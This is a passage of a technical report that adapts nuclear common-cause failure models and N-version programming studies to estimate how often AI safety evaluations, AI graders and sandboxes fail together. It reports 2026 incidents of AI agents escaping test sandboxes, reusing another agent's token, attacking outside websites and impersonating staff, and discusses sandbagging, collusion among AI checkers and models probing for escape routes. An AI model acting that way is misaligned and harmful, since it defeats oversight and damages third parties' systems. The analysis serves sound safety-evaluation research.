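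The choice of formula also depends on the testing schedule. The formula above suits components tested at the same time. If operators test one component at a time, and check the others only when that one fails, the guides use a different formula, which omits the factor k/αₜ. With the same alpha factors and 5%, this would give a 0.25% chance that all four labs fail together. Stott and colleagues argue that the second formula is inconsistent with the definition of the alpha factors, partly because it treats the frequency of failure events as a component's failure rate. Both formulas are still in use, and Degonish (2026) works on estimates for the second in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. Anyone who uses published alpha factors needs to know which formula goes with them.

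### When several labs share a vendor

If each check's own miss rate stays the same, more sharing between stacked checks always raises the chance that a dangerous model gets through. Sharing between parallel labs can help or hurt.

Suppose that the four labs use four unrelated vendors, and each lab still has a 5% chance of failure per year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. Now suppose that every failure comes from a single vendor and affects all four labs. The chance of at least one failure falls to 5%, but the chance that all four fail rises to 5%.

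| In one year | No sharing | Partly shared (beta factor) | Partly shared (alpha factors) | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lab fails | 18.5% | 14.3% | 15.0% | 5% |
| At least two labs fail | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5% |
| All four labs fail | 0.0006% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the middle columns, which use the record from the previous example, the beta factor overstates the chance that all four labs fail but understates the chance that at least two do.

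The expected number of failures is the same in every column because each lab's own risk is always 5%. If two failures are exactly twice as bad as one, sharing doesn't change the expected harm, but it concentrates the failures in fewer years, with more failures in each.

Sharing a vendor is worse when the surviving labs can compensate for a failure. For example, if one lab loses its outside tests shortly before a release, another lab's evaluator may have time to step in. If all four labs lose their tests in the same week, there may be no evaluator available to help. Suppose a failure causes one unit of harm per lab, but 100 units if all four fail together. The expected harm is then about 0.2 units per year with separate vendors and 5 units with a fully shared vendor.

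Sharing a vendor can be better when a single failure could cause most of the harm. Suppose a vendor leaks an unreleased model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Leaking three more models may add little harm. If the first leak causes 100 units of harm and the others add none, the expected harm is 18.5 units per year with four separate vendors, since any of them could leak, and 5 units per year with a shared one.

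That second comparison assumes a shared vendor is no more likely to fail than a separate one. A vendor with four large customers may be able to afford better security, but it is also a more attractive target for thieves. In the leak example, sharing would stop being an advantage if it raised the vendor's yearly risk above 18.5%.

The possible benefit also applies only between labs. A vendor that serves several labs, and whose tests overlap with their internal ones, could make the labs' failures more likely as well as more correlated.

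This gives an individual lab little reason to avoid a popular vendor. Its own risk is 5% throughout the table, and the harm from all the labs failing together falls largely on other people.

### Faults that expose everyone but harm only some

Some shared faults only create an opportunity for failure. Irregular's open internet connection, for example, did no harm until a model found it and attacked something outside.

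The binomial failure rate model fits shared evaluation infrastructure better than the beta factor model does. In this model, shocks arrive at random, and each exposed component then fails independently with probability p. The NRC guide distinguishes these shocks from lethal shocks, which always disable every component. If a shock reaches four labs and p is 0.5, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, while the chance that at least one fails is 94%. If p is 0.9, the chance that all four fail is 66%.

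This separates two ways to reduce the risk. The vendor can make shocks less frequent, for example by checking its network settings. Each lab can lower its own p by using better monitoring or by training its model to stop when it reaches a real system.

A shock that harms nobody usually leaves no incident to count. Stott and colleagues point out that analysts therefore can't estimate the shock rate directly from failure data. For example, if Irregular had opened the connection for a week and no model had used it, there would be no public record of it.

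### How AI testing breaks the assumptions

All of these formulas were developed for equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The basic argument about shared causes also applies to AI testing, but several of the assumptions do not.

The first assumption is that the components are similar. In 2025 the NRC described a suitable group as components that are usually alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Evaluators can differ in all of these. They also have different miss rates, so a single β no longer works. Suppose one check misses 5% of dangerous models, another misses 20%, and a shared cause makes both miss the same 2%. β would be 0.4 for the first check and 0.1 for the second. An analyst can still calculate the chance that both miss, as 0.03 × 0.18 + 0.02 ≈ 0.025, but must estimate the shared 2% directly.

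An analyst also cannot simply borrow a typical value from the nuclear industry for AI graders, because alpha factors there vary widely by component and cause of failure. Ma and colleagues report that the starting estimates of alpha factors for multiple failures are 40–70% lower than the general average for pumps, but two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water. For one type of pump failure, the alpha factor for two components failing together was about 1.1% overall and 3.5% for environmental causes.

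Even data of the right kind may cover a different form of sharing from the one being modelled. US nuclear data mostly cover failures within a single reactor, and Ma and colleagues explain that applying them to equipment in different reactors would probably overstate the risk, because the connections between reactors are weaker. For AI, a β measured inside one lab could instead be too low for failures across labs, because one lab's stacked checks may come from several organisations with different tasks, while four competing labs used the same test environment at Irregular.

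The formulas also assume stable failure rates, which even nuclear plants don't fully have. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants between 1997 and 2001, but only 13 between 2017 and 2020. AI models change much faster, and Dung and Mai warn that some safety techniques may work only up to a certain level of ability. A check's miss rate could therefore jump from one model to the next. For example, a β estimated on models that rarely cheated would be of little use for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so much that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

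One failure can also cause the next, which is different from two failures sharing a cause. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick normally put such chains directly into the fault tree. When GPT-5.6 Sol reused another agent's access token in AISI's July test, its action depended on what that agent had already done, so a fixed β would be unsuitable. An analyst would need to estimate the probability of the second failure both with and without the first.

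The largest difference from a broken pump is that an AI model can respond to the test. If a model deliberately underperforms, the cause of the miss is in the model, so every evaluator faces it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of successfully hiding its abilities in all its tests. The chance that every check misses the danger is then at least 5%, even if the checks share no staff, software or tasks.

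A model can also search for a weakness. If a sandbox has 20 possible ways out, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, a process that tries one at random escapes 1% of the time, while a model that tries all 20 escapes 18% of the time. The probability of a containment failure therefore depends on the model's ability and persistence as well as the quality of the sandbox, and it can rise with each new model even if the evaluator changes nothing.

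## Why separately built checks still fail together

Evaluators that share no owners, staff, software or tasks could still miss the same dangers, because some dangers are hard for anyone to detect. Much of the evidence for this comes from software engineering, where people have tried to make failures independent by building several versions of the same program.

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using two-version systems in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

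### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

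Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

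To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. This works out at about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number they observed. They measured the gap in standard deviations:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation ≈ (1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100.

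A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a shared classroom can't explain the joint failures. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

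Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 0.0007 of the inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would have failed on closer to 0.000001 of the inputs.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually, tested too little and solved a small problem with a six-page specification. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

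Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their results. Their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults, but quite different faults can make most versions fail on the same input, and the vote then fails. UCLA's longer specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since analysed 20 programs and also concluded that separately written versions do not fail independently.

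Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the statistics, because the critics had not published a test of independence. The critics' complaint that the experiment used students and small programs was fair, but it applied to their own experiments too. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied.

It is less clear whether better testing would remove the shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 61 faults in 20 programs, and fewer than 12% of the faults showed any positive correlation. Some of the shared faults affected as many as 14 programs, but proper testing would easily have found most of them. The two that were difficult to find both came from ambiguities in the specification. But in the reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that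 caused joint failures. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same things as the programmers.

### Why hard cases make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) had already explained mathematically why separate development isn't enough. Its argument applies equally to safety checks. Let x be a hazard, meaning a dangerous ability or behaviour that a check should catch. Of all the checks that competent evaluators might build, let θ(x) be the proportion that would miss x. A hazard with a high θ is hard to detect.

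Now suppose two evaluators build their checks completely separately. For a given hazard, each misses with probability θ(x), and one evaluator's luck has no effect on the other's. The chance that both miss is therefore θ(x)². Averaging over all hazards, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average miss rate, and E[θ]² is the rate at which two checks would both miss a hazard if they failed independently. The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between hazards. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard.

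For example, suppose checks miss 90% of hazards with probability 0.02 and the other 10% with probability 0.6. The average miss rate is

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078.

Independence would put the chance of a double miss at 0.078², or about 0.006. The true figure is

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.036,

which is six times as high. The gap widens with every further check:

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with hard and easy hazards | Ratio |
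|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0061 | 0.0364 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.00047 | 0.0216 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.000037 | 0.0130 | 350 |

Separately built checks still fail together because a hazard that one check misses is probably hard to detect. Hard hazards make up 10% of the total but cause 77% of the misses. If the first check misses a hazard, the chance that the second will miss it too rises from 8% to 47%.

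A beta factor of about 0.44 would give the same result for two checks, although these two share no components. It would understate the benefit of adding more checks, because each further check here still removes about 40% of the remaining risk.

Lowering the average miss rate helps little if the checks improve only on the easy hazards. Halving the miss rate on the easy hazards leaves the chance that both checks miss a hazard at about 0.036, while halving it on the hard hazards cuts that chance to about 0.009.

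Reliable versions can also be far from independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes 17 with the differences in difficulty between inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They had no data on real differences, so the 17 is only an illustration.

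The formula gives an average over all the pairs of checks that evaluators might have built, so a particular pair could do better or worse. Measuring θ for a hazard would require building many checks and trying them all on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to measure the reliability of the actual pair. The same applies to a lab with two evaluators, which can't multiply their miss rates even if the evaluators have never spoken to each other.

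### Methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when teams deliberately use different ones. If checks of type A miss hazard x with probability θA(x), and checks of type B with probability θB(x), then

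P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same hazards tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when hazards that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The pair then does better than two independent checks would.

Suppose that method A has the miss rates from the previous example. Method B has the same ones, but the 10% of hazards that it finds hard may be different. The result depends on how many of the hard hazards are the same:

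| A's hard hazards that are also hard for B | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0364 | 6 times as high |
| Half | 0.0195 | 3 times as high |
| One in ten | 0.0061 | The same |
| None | 0.0027 | Less than half |

The two methods match independence only if their hard hazards overlap no more than they would by chance.

Using a different method for the second check may not help if that method is worse. Suppose method B misses half of all hazards, regardless of how hard each one is for A. The covariance is zero, but the chance of a double miss is 0.078 × 0.5 = 0.039, slightly higher than with a second check of type A. Mixing methods is more likely to help when they are about equally good, because the double-miss rate of an A–B pair is never higher than the average of the rates for an A–A pair and a B–B pair.

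There is little evidence of negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value for a real system. A lab can still hope that very different methods, such as an automated hacking test and an expert reading transcripts, share fewer hard hazards than two automated hacking tests do.

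### Programs written by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked each combination for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case screening and went on to a million random tests.

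At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29). Most of the failures came from a few kinds of bug that recurred across tools and languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

As with the students, voting helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

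There were about four times as many joint failures as expected, compared with ten times in the original experiment. This doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than students, because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 20 fail, so it can hide large clusters. Voting reduced failures only threefold with the agents' programs, compared with more than fifteenfold with the students'.

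*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira et al., 2026) uses a measure that is easier to interpret, "redundancy effectiveness", which is the actual improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. Suppose five programs are each right 80% of the time. If they failed independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the vote is actually right 86% of the time, the gain is 6 points, and redundancy effectiveness is 6/14, or 43%.

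*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covered 224 problems, 12 models and five programming languages. A vote of five programs achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and the choice of models mattered far more than the language or the style of prompt. This suggests that evaluators would get less protection from giving one AI grader several differently worded instructions than from using different models.

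### AI models as graders

Evaluators use AI models to score many tests. If models make correlated mistakes, several graders may miss the same dangerous answer, and a grader may miss the mistakes of a model similar to it.

According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after correcting for chance agreement. Across many pairs of models, they found that errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Panickssery and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found that AI judges score their own writing more generously than human annotators do, especially when they are good at recognising it.

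The trend with capability is a concern for evaluators who upgrade their graders. Each better grader should miss less, but it may share a larger proportion of its remaining misses with the other graders.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a related setting, the screening of AI agents' actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have. When one of the judges was paired with a rule-based filter, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

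Correlated misses are especially harmful when graders vote. Suppose an evaluator uses AI graders with the miss rates from the earlier example, and reports a danger only if most of them detect it. A single grader misses 7.8% of hazards, a panel of three misses 6.6%, and a panel of five misses 6.8%. Most graders miss the hard hazards, so a larger panel is more likely to outvote those that detect them. Eckhardt and Lee showed that majority voting can get worse this way as the number of versions grows.

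If the evaluator instead investigates whenever any of the three graders raises an alarm, the panel misses only 2.2% of hazards, but people have more false alarms to check.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. Of the hazards that at least one of two graders above missed, both missed 30%, so comparing their scores would not reveal those hazards. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 4%. Evaluators may still treat agreement as a sign that both graders are right. Supporters of N-version programming similarly proposed, for testing software, accepting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it.

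The second problem, a grader that resembles the model under test, needs a different measurement. Ghanem adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to the case where one AI system produces the work and another checks it. He proposes the ratio

ρ = (share of the model's own flaws that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted flaws that it misses).

ρ is a grader's miss rate on flaws the tested model made itself, divided by its miss rate on planted flaws. A value of 1 would indicate independence. If a grader misses 30% of the model's own flaws but 12% of the planted ones, ρ is 2.5. However, the model's own flaws may be subtler than the planted ones, which would raise ρ for any grader. Running an unrelated grader on the same two sets would help show whether the high ρ comes from this difference or from the first grader's resemblance to the tested model. If the unrelated grader's ρ were also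 about 2.5, resemblance would probably not be the reason.

The extreme case is a model that grades its own answers, which is the default in Inspect. A grader from another company should help, but Ghanem warns that models from different companies often learn from overlapping public data. He cites a study in which nine models wrote about 331,000 programs and made broadly the same coding errors.

Ghanem expects tools that don't rely on a language model's judgement to be more independent. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, a program can compare the submitted flag with the correct one, so a persuasive but wrong answer won't pass. But the program can check only what its designers specified, so it would not detect that a model had broken into the wrong company's systems on the way to the correct flag.

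Human graders should also differ from AI graders in what they miss. Ghanem argues that this advantage shrinks if the humans see the AI's verdict before forming their own, because they may adopt its assumptions.

### Conditions that defeat several methods at once

Dung and Mai approached the question from a different direction, by asking which circumstances would defeat a safety technique. They compared seven ways of making AI models safe:

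- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* replaces those people with another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training* has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.
- *Debate* has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
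- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger model on the results.

They then judged which of seven conditions would undermine each technique:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
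| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
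| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions, so using all three may add much less protection than it seems. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, which makes them a more promising pair if developers can get them to work together.

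Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries in their table are debatable. For example, they write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the table.

Their analysis leaves out safety evaluations, which they considered a promising addition because evaluations work differently. Still, most of the conditions have a counterpart in testing. Feigned good behaviour, like sandbagging, could fool every evaluator who judges a model by what it does, and a sudden jump in ability could make several evaluators' tests obsolete at once. If judging work is no easier than doing it, human experts and AI graders could both approve an answer that neither fully understands, though a program that checks for a flag would be unaffected.

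Betley and colleagues, whom Dung and Mai cite, found that training models on the narrow task of writing insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated ways. If a lab trained a model further after its safety tests and caused a similar change, all the earlier results would come from a safer model than the one it released.

Collusion applies to fewer kinds of checks because it requires an AI checker. It could affect AI graders and monitors, but not a human expert who reads the transcripts without AI help.

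Counting the conditions two checks share doesn't show how often they will fail together, because some conditions are much more likely than others. Suppose one pair of checks shares a single condition that has a 5% chance of arising and always makes both fail. Another pair shares four such conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of arising. The second pair's risk of failing together because of these conditions is at most 0.4%, less than a tenth of the first pair's.

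## Estimating the common-cause fraction from few incidents

To use any of these models, an analyst needs a value for the beta factor. Nuclear engineers estimate theirs from thousands of recorded failures, while AI testing had three well-documented containment failures in the summer of 2026. An analyst can estimate the factor by counting such incidents, scoring a set of checks against a list of questions, or running an experiment. Counting takes the least effort, but the estimate depends heavily on what counts as one event.

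### Counting the containment failures of summer 2026

Irregular's open connection affected four labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute's test with deliberate internet access affected two, Anthropic and OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face involved only OpenAI's models. That makes seven lab-level failures, six of them in events that affected more than one lab, so

β = (4 + 2) / (4 + 2 + 1) = 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

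Another analyst might treat each lab's disclosure as a separate event. There would then be seven events with one lab each, and β would be zero. A third might attribute all the incidents to the open internet access and disabled safety filters that AISI described as common practice in frontier evaluations. There would then be one event affecting all four labs, and β would be 1.

A sensible rule is to count failures as one event if a single fix would have prevented them all. Closing Irregular's connection would have prevented the break-ins by all four labs' models during its tests, but not the incidents at AISI or OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases came from different control failures, and that conflating them would lead to the wrong remedies. The same rule applies within an event. AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions but explained that they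 formed a few connected behaviours, so they shouldn't count as 19 failures.

The rule supports a figure of 0.86 for how often labs share containment failures. Using this figure in the formula for stacked checks would be a mistake, because that formula takes the fraction of misses that several checks on one model share.

### Impact vectors for uncertain events

Analysts are often unsure how many components an event affected. They can record this uncertainty in an impact vector, a list of weights for the possibilities that one component failed, two failed, and so on.

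*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes three judgements behind these weights in the US nuclear database. The analyst judges how badly each component was degraded, whether the failures were close enough in time, and how likely it is that they shared a cause. An event counts as complete only if every component failed fully, at effectively the same time, from a definitely shared cause.

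The failures in the Irregular case may not have had a single shared cause, because Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding as well as a misconfiguration. An analyst might assign a 90% probability to one fault having affected all four labs and 10% to Anthropic's failure having had its own cause. In the second case, there would be two events, one affecting Anthropic and one affecting the other three labs.

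In AISI's case, OpenAI's model took only two of the 19 actions. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that this was serious enough to count as a failure for OpenAI. The impact vectors are then:

| Event | One lab | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| AISI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

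Multiplying each total by its number of labs gives 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 3.6 = 6.5 lab failures. Shared events account for 4.9 of these, so β is 4.9 / 6.5, or about 0.75. The weights are illustrative, but stating them lets readers see and dispute the analyst's judgement.

Timing could matter more, because the break-ins during Irregular's tests took place over several months. That spread matters a great deal when estimating how many labs will be in trouble in the same week, but not when estimating how many labs one fault can reach, since the connection stayed open. An analyst who gave the timing a weight of 0.5 would count the break-ins as half of a four-lab event and half of four separate events. With the other two events at full weight, β would fall to 4/7, or 0.57.

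The number of labs exposed can also distort the count. If AISI's test exposed only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, it could never have affected four labs. Nuclear analysts adjust for this by "mapping up" an event to a larger group, using a factor ρ for the chance that each additional component would have failed too. With ρ = 0.5, AISI's event is treated as having a 25% chance of affecting two labs, 50% of affecting three and 25% of affecting all four. This raises the original count's β only from 0.86 to 0.88, but ρ is a guess. According to Ma and colleagues, the recommended maximum for US nuclear plants was 0.85 until a 2003 update found this very conservative and lowered it to 0.50.

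### Adding a prior

Three events are too few to determine four alpha factors. A Bayesian estimate combines them with a prior, which represents what the analyst believed before seeing the data. For alpha factors, the prior works like a stock of imaginary past events. If it contains Aₖ events that affected k labs, and A events in total, then

estimated αₖ = (Aₖ + nₖ) / (A + N),

where nₖ is the number of real events that affected k labs and N is the number of real events of all sizes.

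Nuclear analysts have built such priors from experience across the industry. Ma and colleagues describe one version, which uses US data from 1995 to 2005 with 289 partial and 32 complete common-cause events and many more independent failures. For a group of four components, the prior is equivalent to about 85 events: 83.5 with one failure, 1.1 with two, and 0.33 each with three and four. The underlying data amount to more than 4,000 events, but analysts deliberately keep the prior weak so that new evidence can change it.

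On its own, this prior implies a β of about 0.05. Adding the three AI events raises it to only 0.11, because 85 imaginary events outweigh three real ones. An analyst could keep the nuclear proportions but give them less weight:

| Prior | Weight, in events | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.86 |
| Nuclear proportions | 3 | 0.61 |
| Nuclear proportions | 10 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear proportions | 85 | 0.11 |
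| One event of each size | 4 | 0.88 |

The prior in the last row treats every size of event as equally likely, but it is not neutral about β. An event that affects four labs contains four times as many lab failures as an event that affects one, so the prior implies a β of 0.9 before any data arrive.

The nuclear prior should carry less than its full weight here. It describes similar machines at the same plant, where engineers record even minor failures of a single pump, while the public record of AI testing contains mostly incidents serious enough to make the news. Still, the nuclear figures are a reason not to treat 0.86 as typical, because an industry that records its ordinary failures finds that most of them affect one component.

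Even the nuclear priors have changed a lot. For a group of four, the average alpha factor for all four failing was 1.9% in the version based on data from 1980 to 1995, but 0.3% in the 2007 version. Ma and colleagues found that the software behind later parameter estimates still used the 2005 prior, although the accompanying reports published the 2007 one.

A white paper warned that analysts need enough events, both shared and independent, to get meaningful results, and later work repeats the warning. Analysts with too few events should combine similar categories instead of dividing the data finely. For AI testing, this means not making separate estimates for hacking tests, alignment tests and each type of sandbox.

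### The uncertainty interval

Four of the seven failures came from the same fault at Irregular, so the seven are not independent observations. The standard exact method assumes they are, which makes its 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.996 for six shared failures out of seven unreliable.

The independent observations are the events, and two out of three affected more than one lab. The 95% interval for the proportion of events that are shared runs from 9% to 99%. To convert a proportion s into β, suppose that shared events affect three labs on average, as these two did. Then

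β = 3s / (3s + 1 − s),

which gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.997. Even this is too narrow, because the average of three labs also comes from only two events. If shared events usually affected two labs, the lower end would be 0.17.

The three events are therefore fairly good evidence that β between labs is well above zero, provided they are representative and the analyst counts them by fault. They can't distinguish a β of 0.3 from one of 0.9.

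### Adding later events

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, a third-party evaluation company. During an alignment evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data.

The effect on the estimate depends on how many labs' models were involved and whether the three events had one cause. If the three count as one event affecting one lab, β falls from 0.86 to 0.75 (6/8). If they count as one event affecting two labs, β rises to 0.89 (8/9). If they count as three separate single-lab events, β falls to 0.60 (6/10). An analyst unsure which case applies could use an impact vector again.

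Willison has kept a running list of other cases in which AI agents interfered with outside systems:

- OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May.
- OpenAI's agents used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation later found edits and failed exploits by OpenAI's agents on its own sites, which Willison guesses came from the same or a similar swarm.
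- OpenAI added monitoring to its training after a Medicare breach.
- Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

If these four and the Trajectory Labs case are all additional single-lab events, the record has eight events and 12 lab failures. Six of the failures are still in shared events, so β is 0.50. The same interval calculation gives about 0.09 to 0.85.

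Which cases to count depends on what is being estimated. The wiki activity seems to have happened while OpenAI was training models on web research, with no outside evaluator involved. It would count in an estimate of how often labs' containment failures have a shared cause. A narrower estimate, of how often an outside evaluator's failure affects several labs, would exclude it and the Hugging Face break-in, leaving Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs. β would then return to 0.86 if the Trajectory Labs incident affected only one lab.

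It can also be hard to tell where one event ends. METR (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face but left out OpenAI's earlier training incidents and a later compromise of the company's own infrastructure. If the earlier incidents and the later compromise each count as a separate event, β for the summer falls to 6/9, or 0.67.

The estimate also depends on which labs are included in the group. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the cyber-security service for the EU's institutions, lists Kimi K3's exploitation of a sandbox misconfiguration alongside the Meta and AISI cases. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, is not one of the four labs in this estimate. An analyst who adds this case should enlarge the group to five and then ask which of the earlier faults could have affected Moonshot.

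### Incidents that never reach the record

Google knew about its cases in July but confirmed them only in September. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as one incident and does not mention Google. Without Google, the Irregular event would involve three labs, and β would be 5/6, or 0.83, almost the same as with four. But the alpha factor for the worst outcome, all four labs failing together, would fall from one third to zero.

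Hidden single-lab failures would have a larger effect on β. If the four labs had ten that they never disclosed, β for the summer would be 6/17, or 0.35. These failures are also more likely to stay hidden than a fault that affects four labs, because only one lab has to keep quiet.

Suppose each affected lab has an independent 30% chance of making a failure public, and that one disclosure is enough to expose the whole event. The public would learn of 30% of single-lab events, 51% of two-lab events and 76% of four-lab events. To correct for this, an analyst can divide the lab failures in each kind of event by its chance of becoming public:

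- Hugging Face: 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3
- AISI: 2 / 0.51 ≈ 3.9
- Irregular: 4 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3

Shared events then account for 9.2 of 12.5 lab failures, and β falls from 0.86 to 0.73. The 30% is invented, and real disclosures are not independent. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it urged other labs to do the same. Once Anthropic had found the problem at Irregular, that vendor could alert its other customers. A fault in one lab's private sandbox would not lead investigators to an unrelated fault in another's in this way. Shared failures are therefore easier to find, which biases β upwards.

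Incident counts are also biased in the other direction, because they omit shared faults that no model exploits. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could reveal more events involving two or more labs. The public record doesn't show which bias is larger.

An analyst can estimate β without knowing how many tests were trouble-free, but needs that number, which is unknown, to estimate how often failures happen. With a β of 0.86, a lab's yearly risk of a shared failure is 43% if its total risk is 50%, but less than 1% if its total risk is 1%. Irregular's published incident rate can't substitute for the missing count, because its simulations were not independent.

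The NRC warns that uncertainties in common-cause models can exaggerate the risk enough to affect decisions. A lab that overestimates shared failures might spend money separating providers when stronger sandboxes would have helped more.

Even with these corrections, containment data would not provide an estimate for misses. Estimating misses would require cases in which a model passed several checks and later turned out to be dangerous, along with evidence of what each check missed. A lab could wait years for enough of these cases.

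### Scoring the checks with a list of questions

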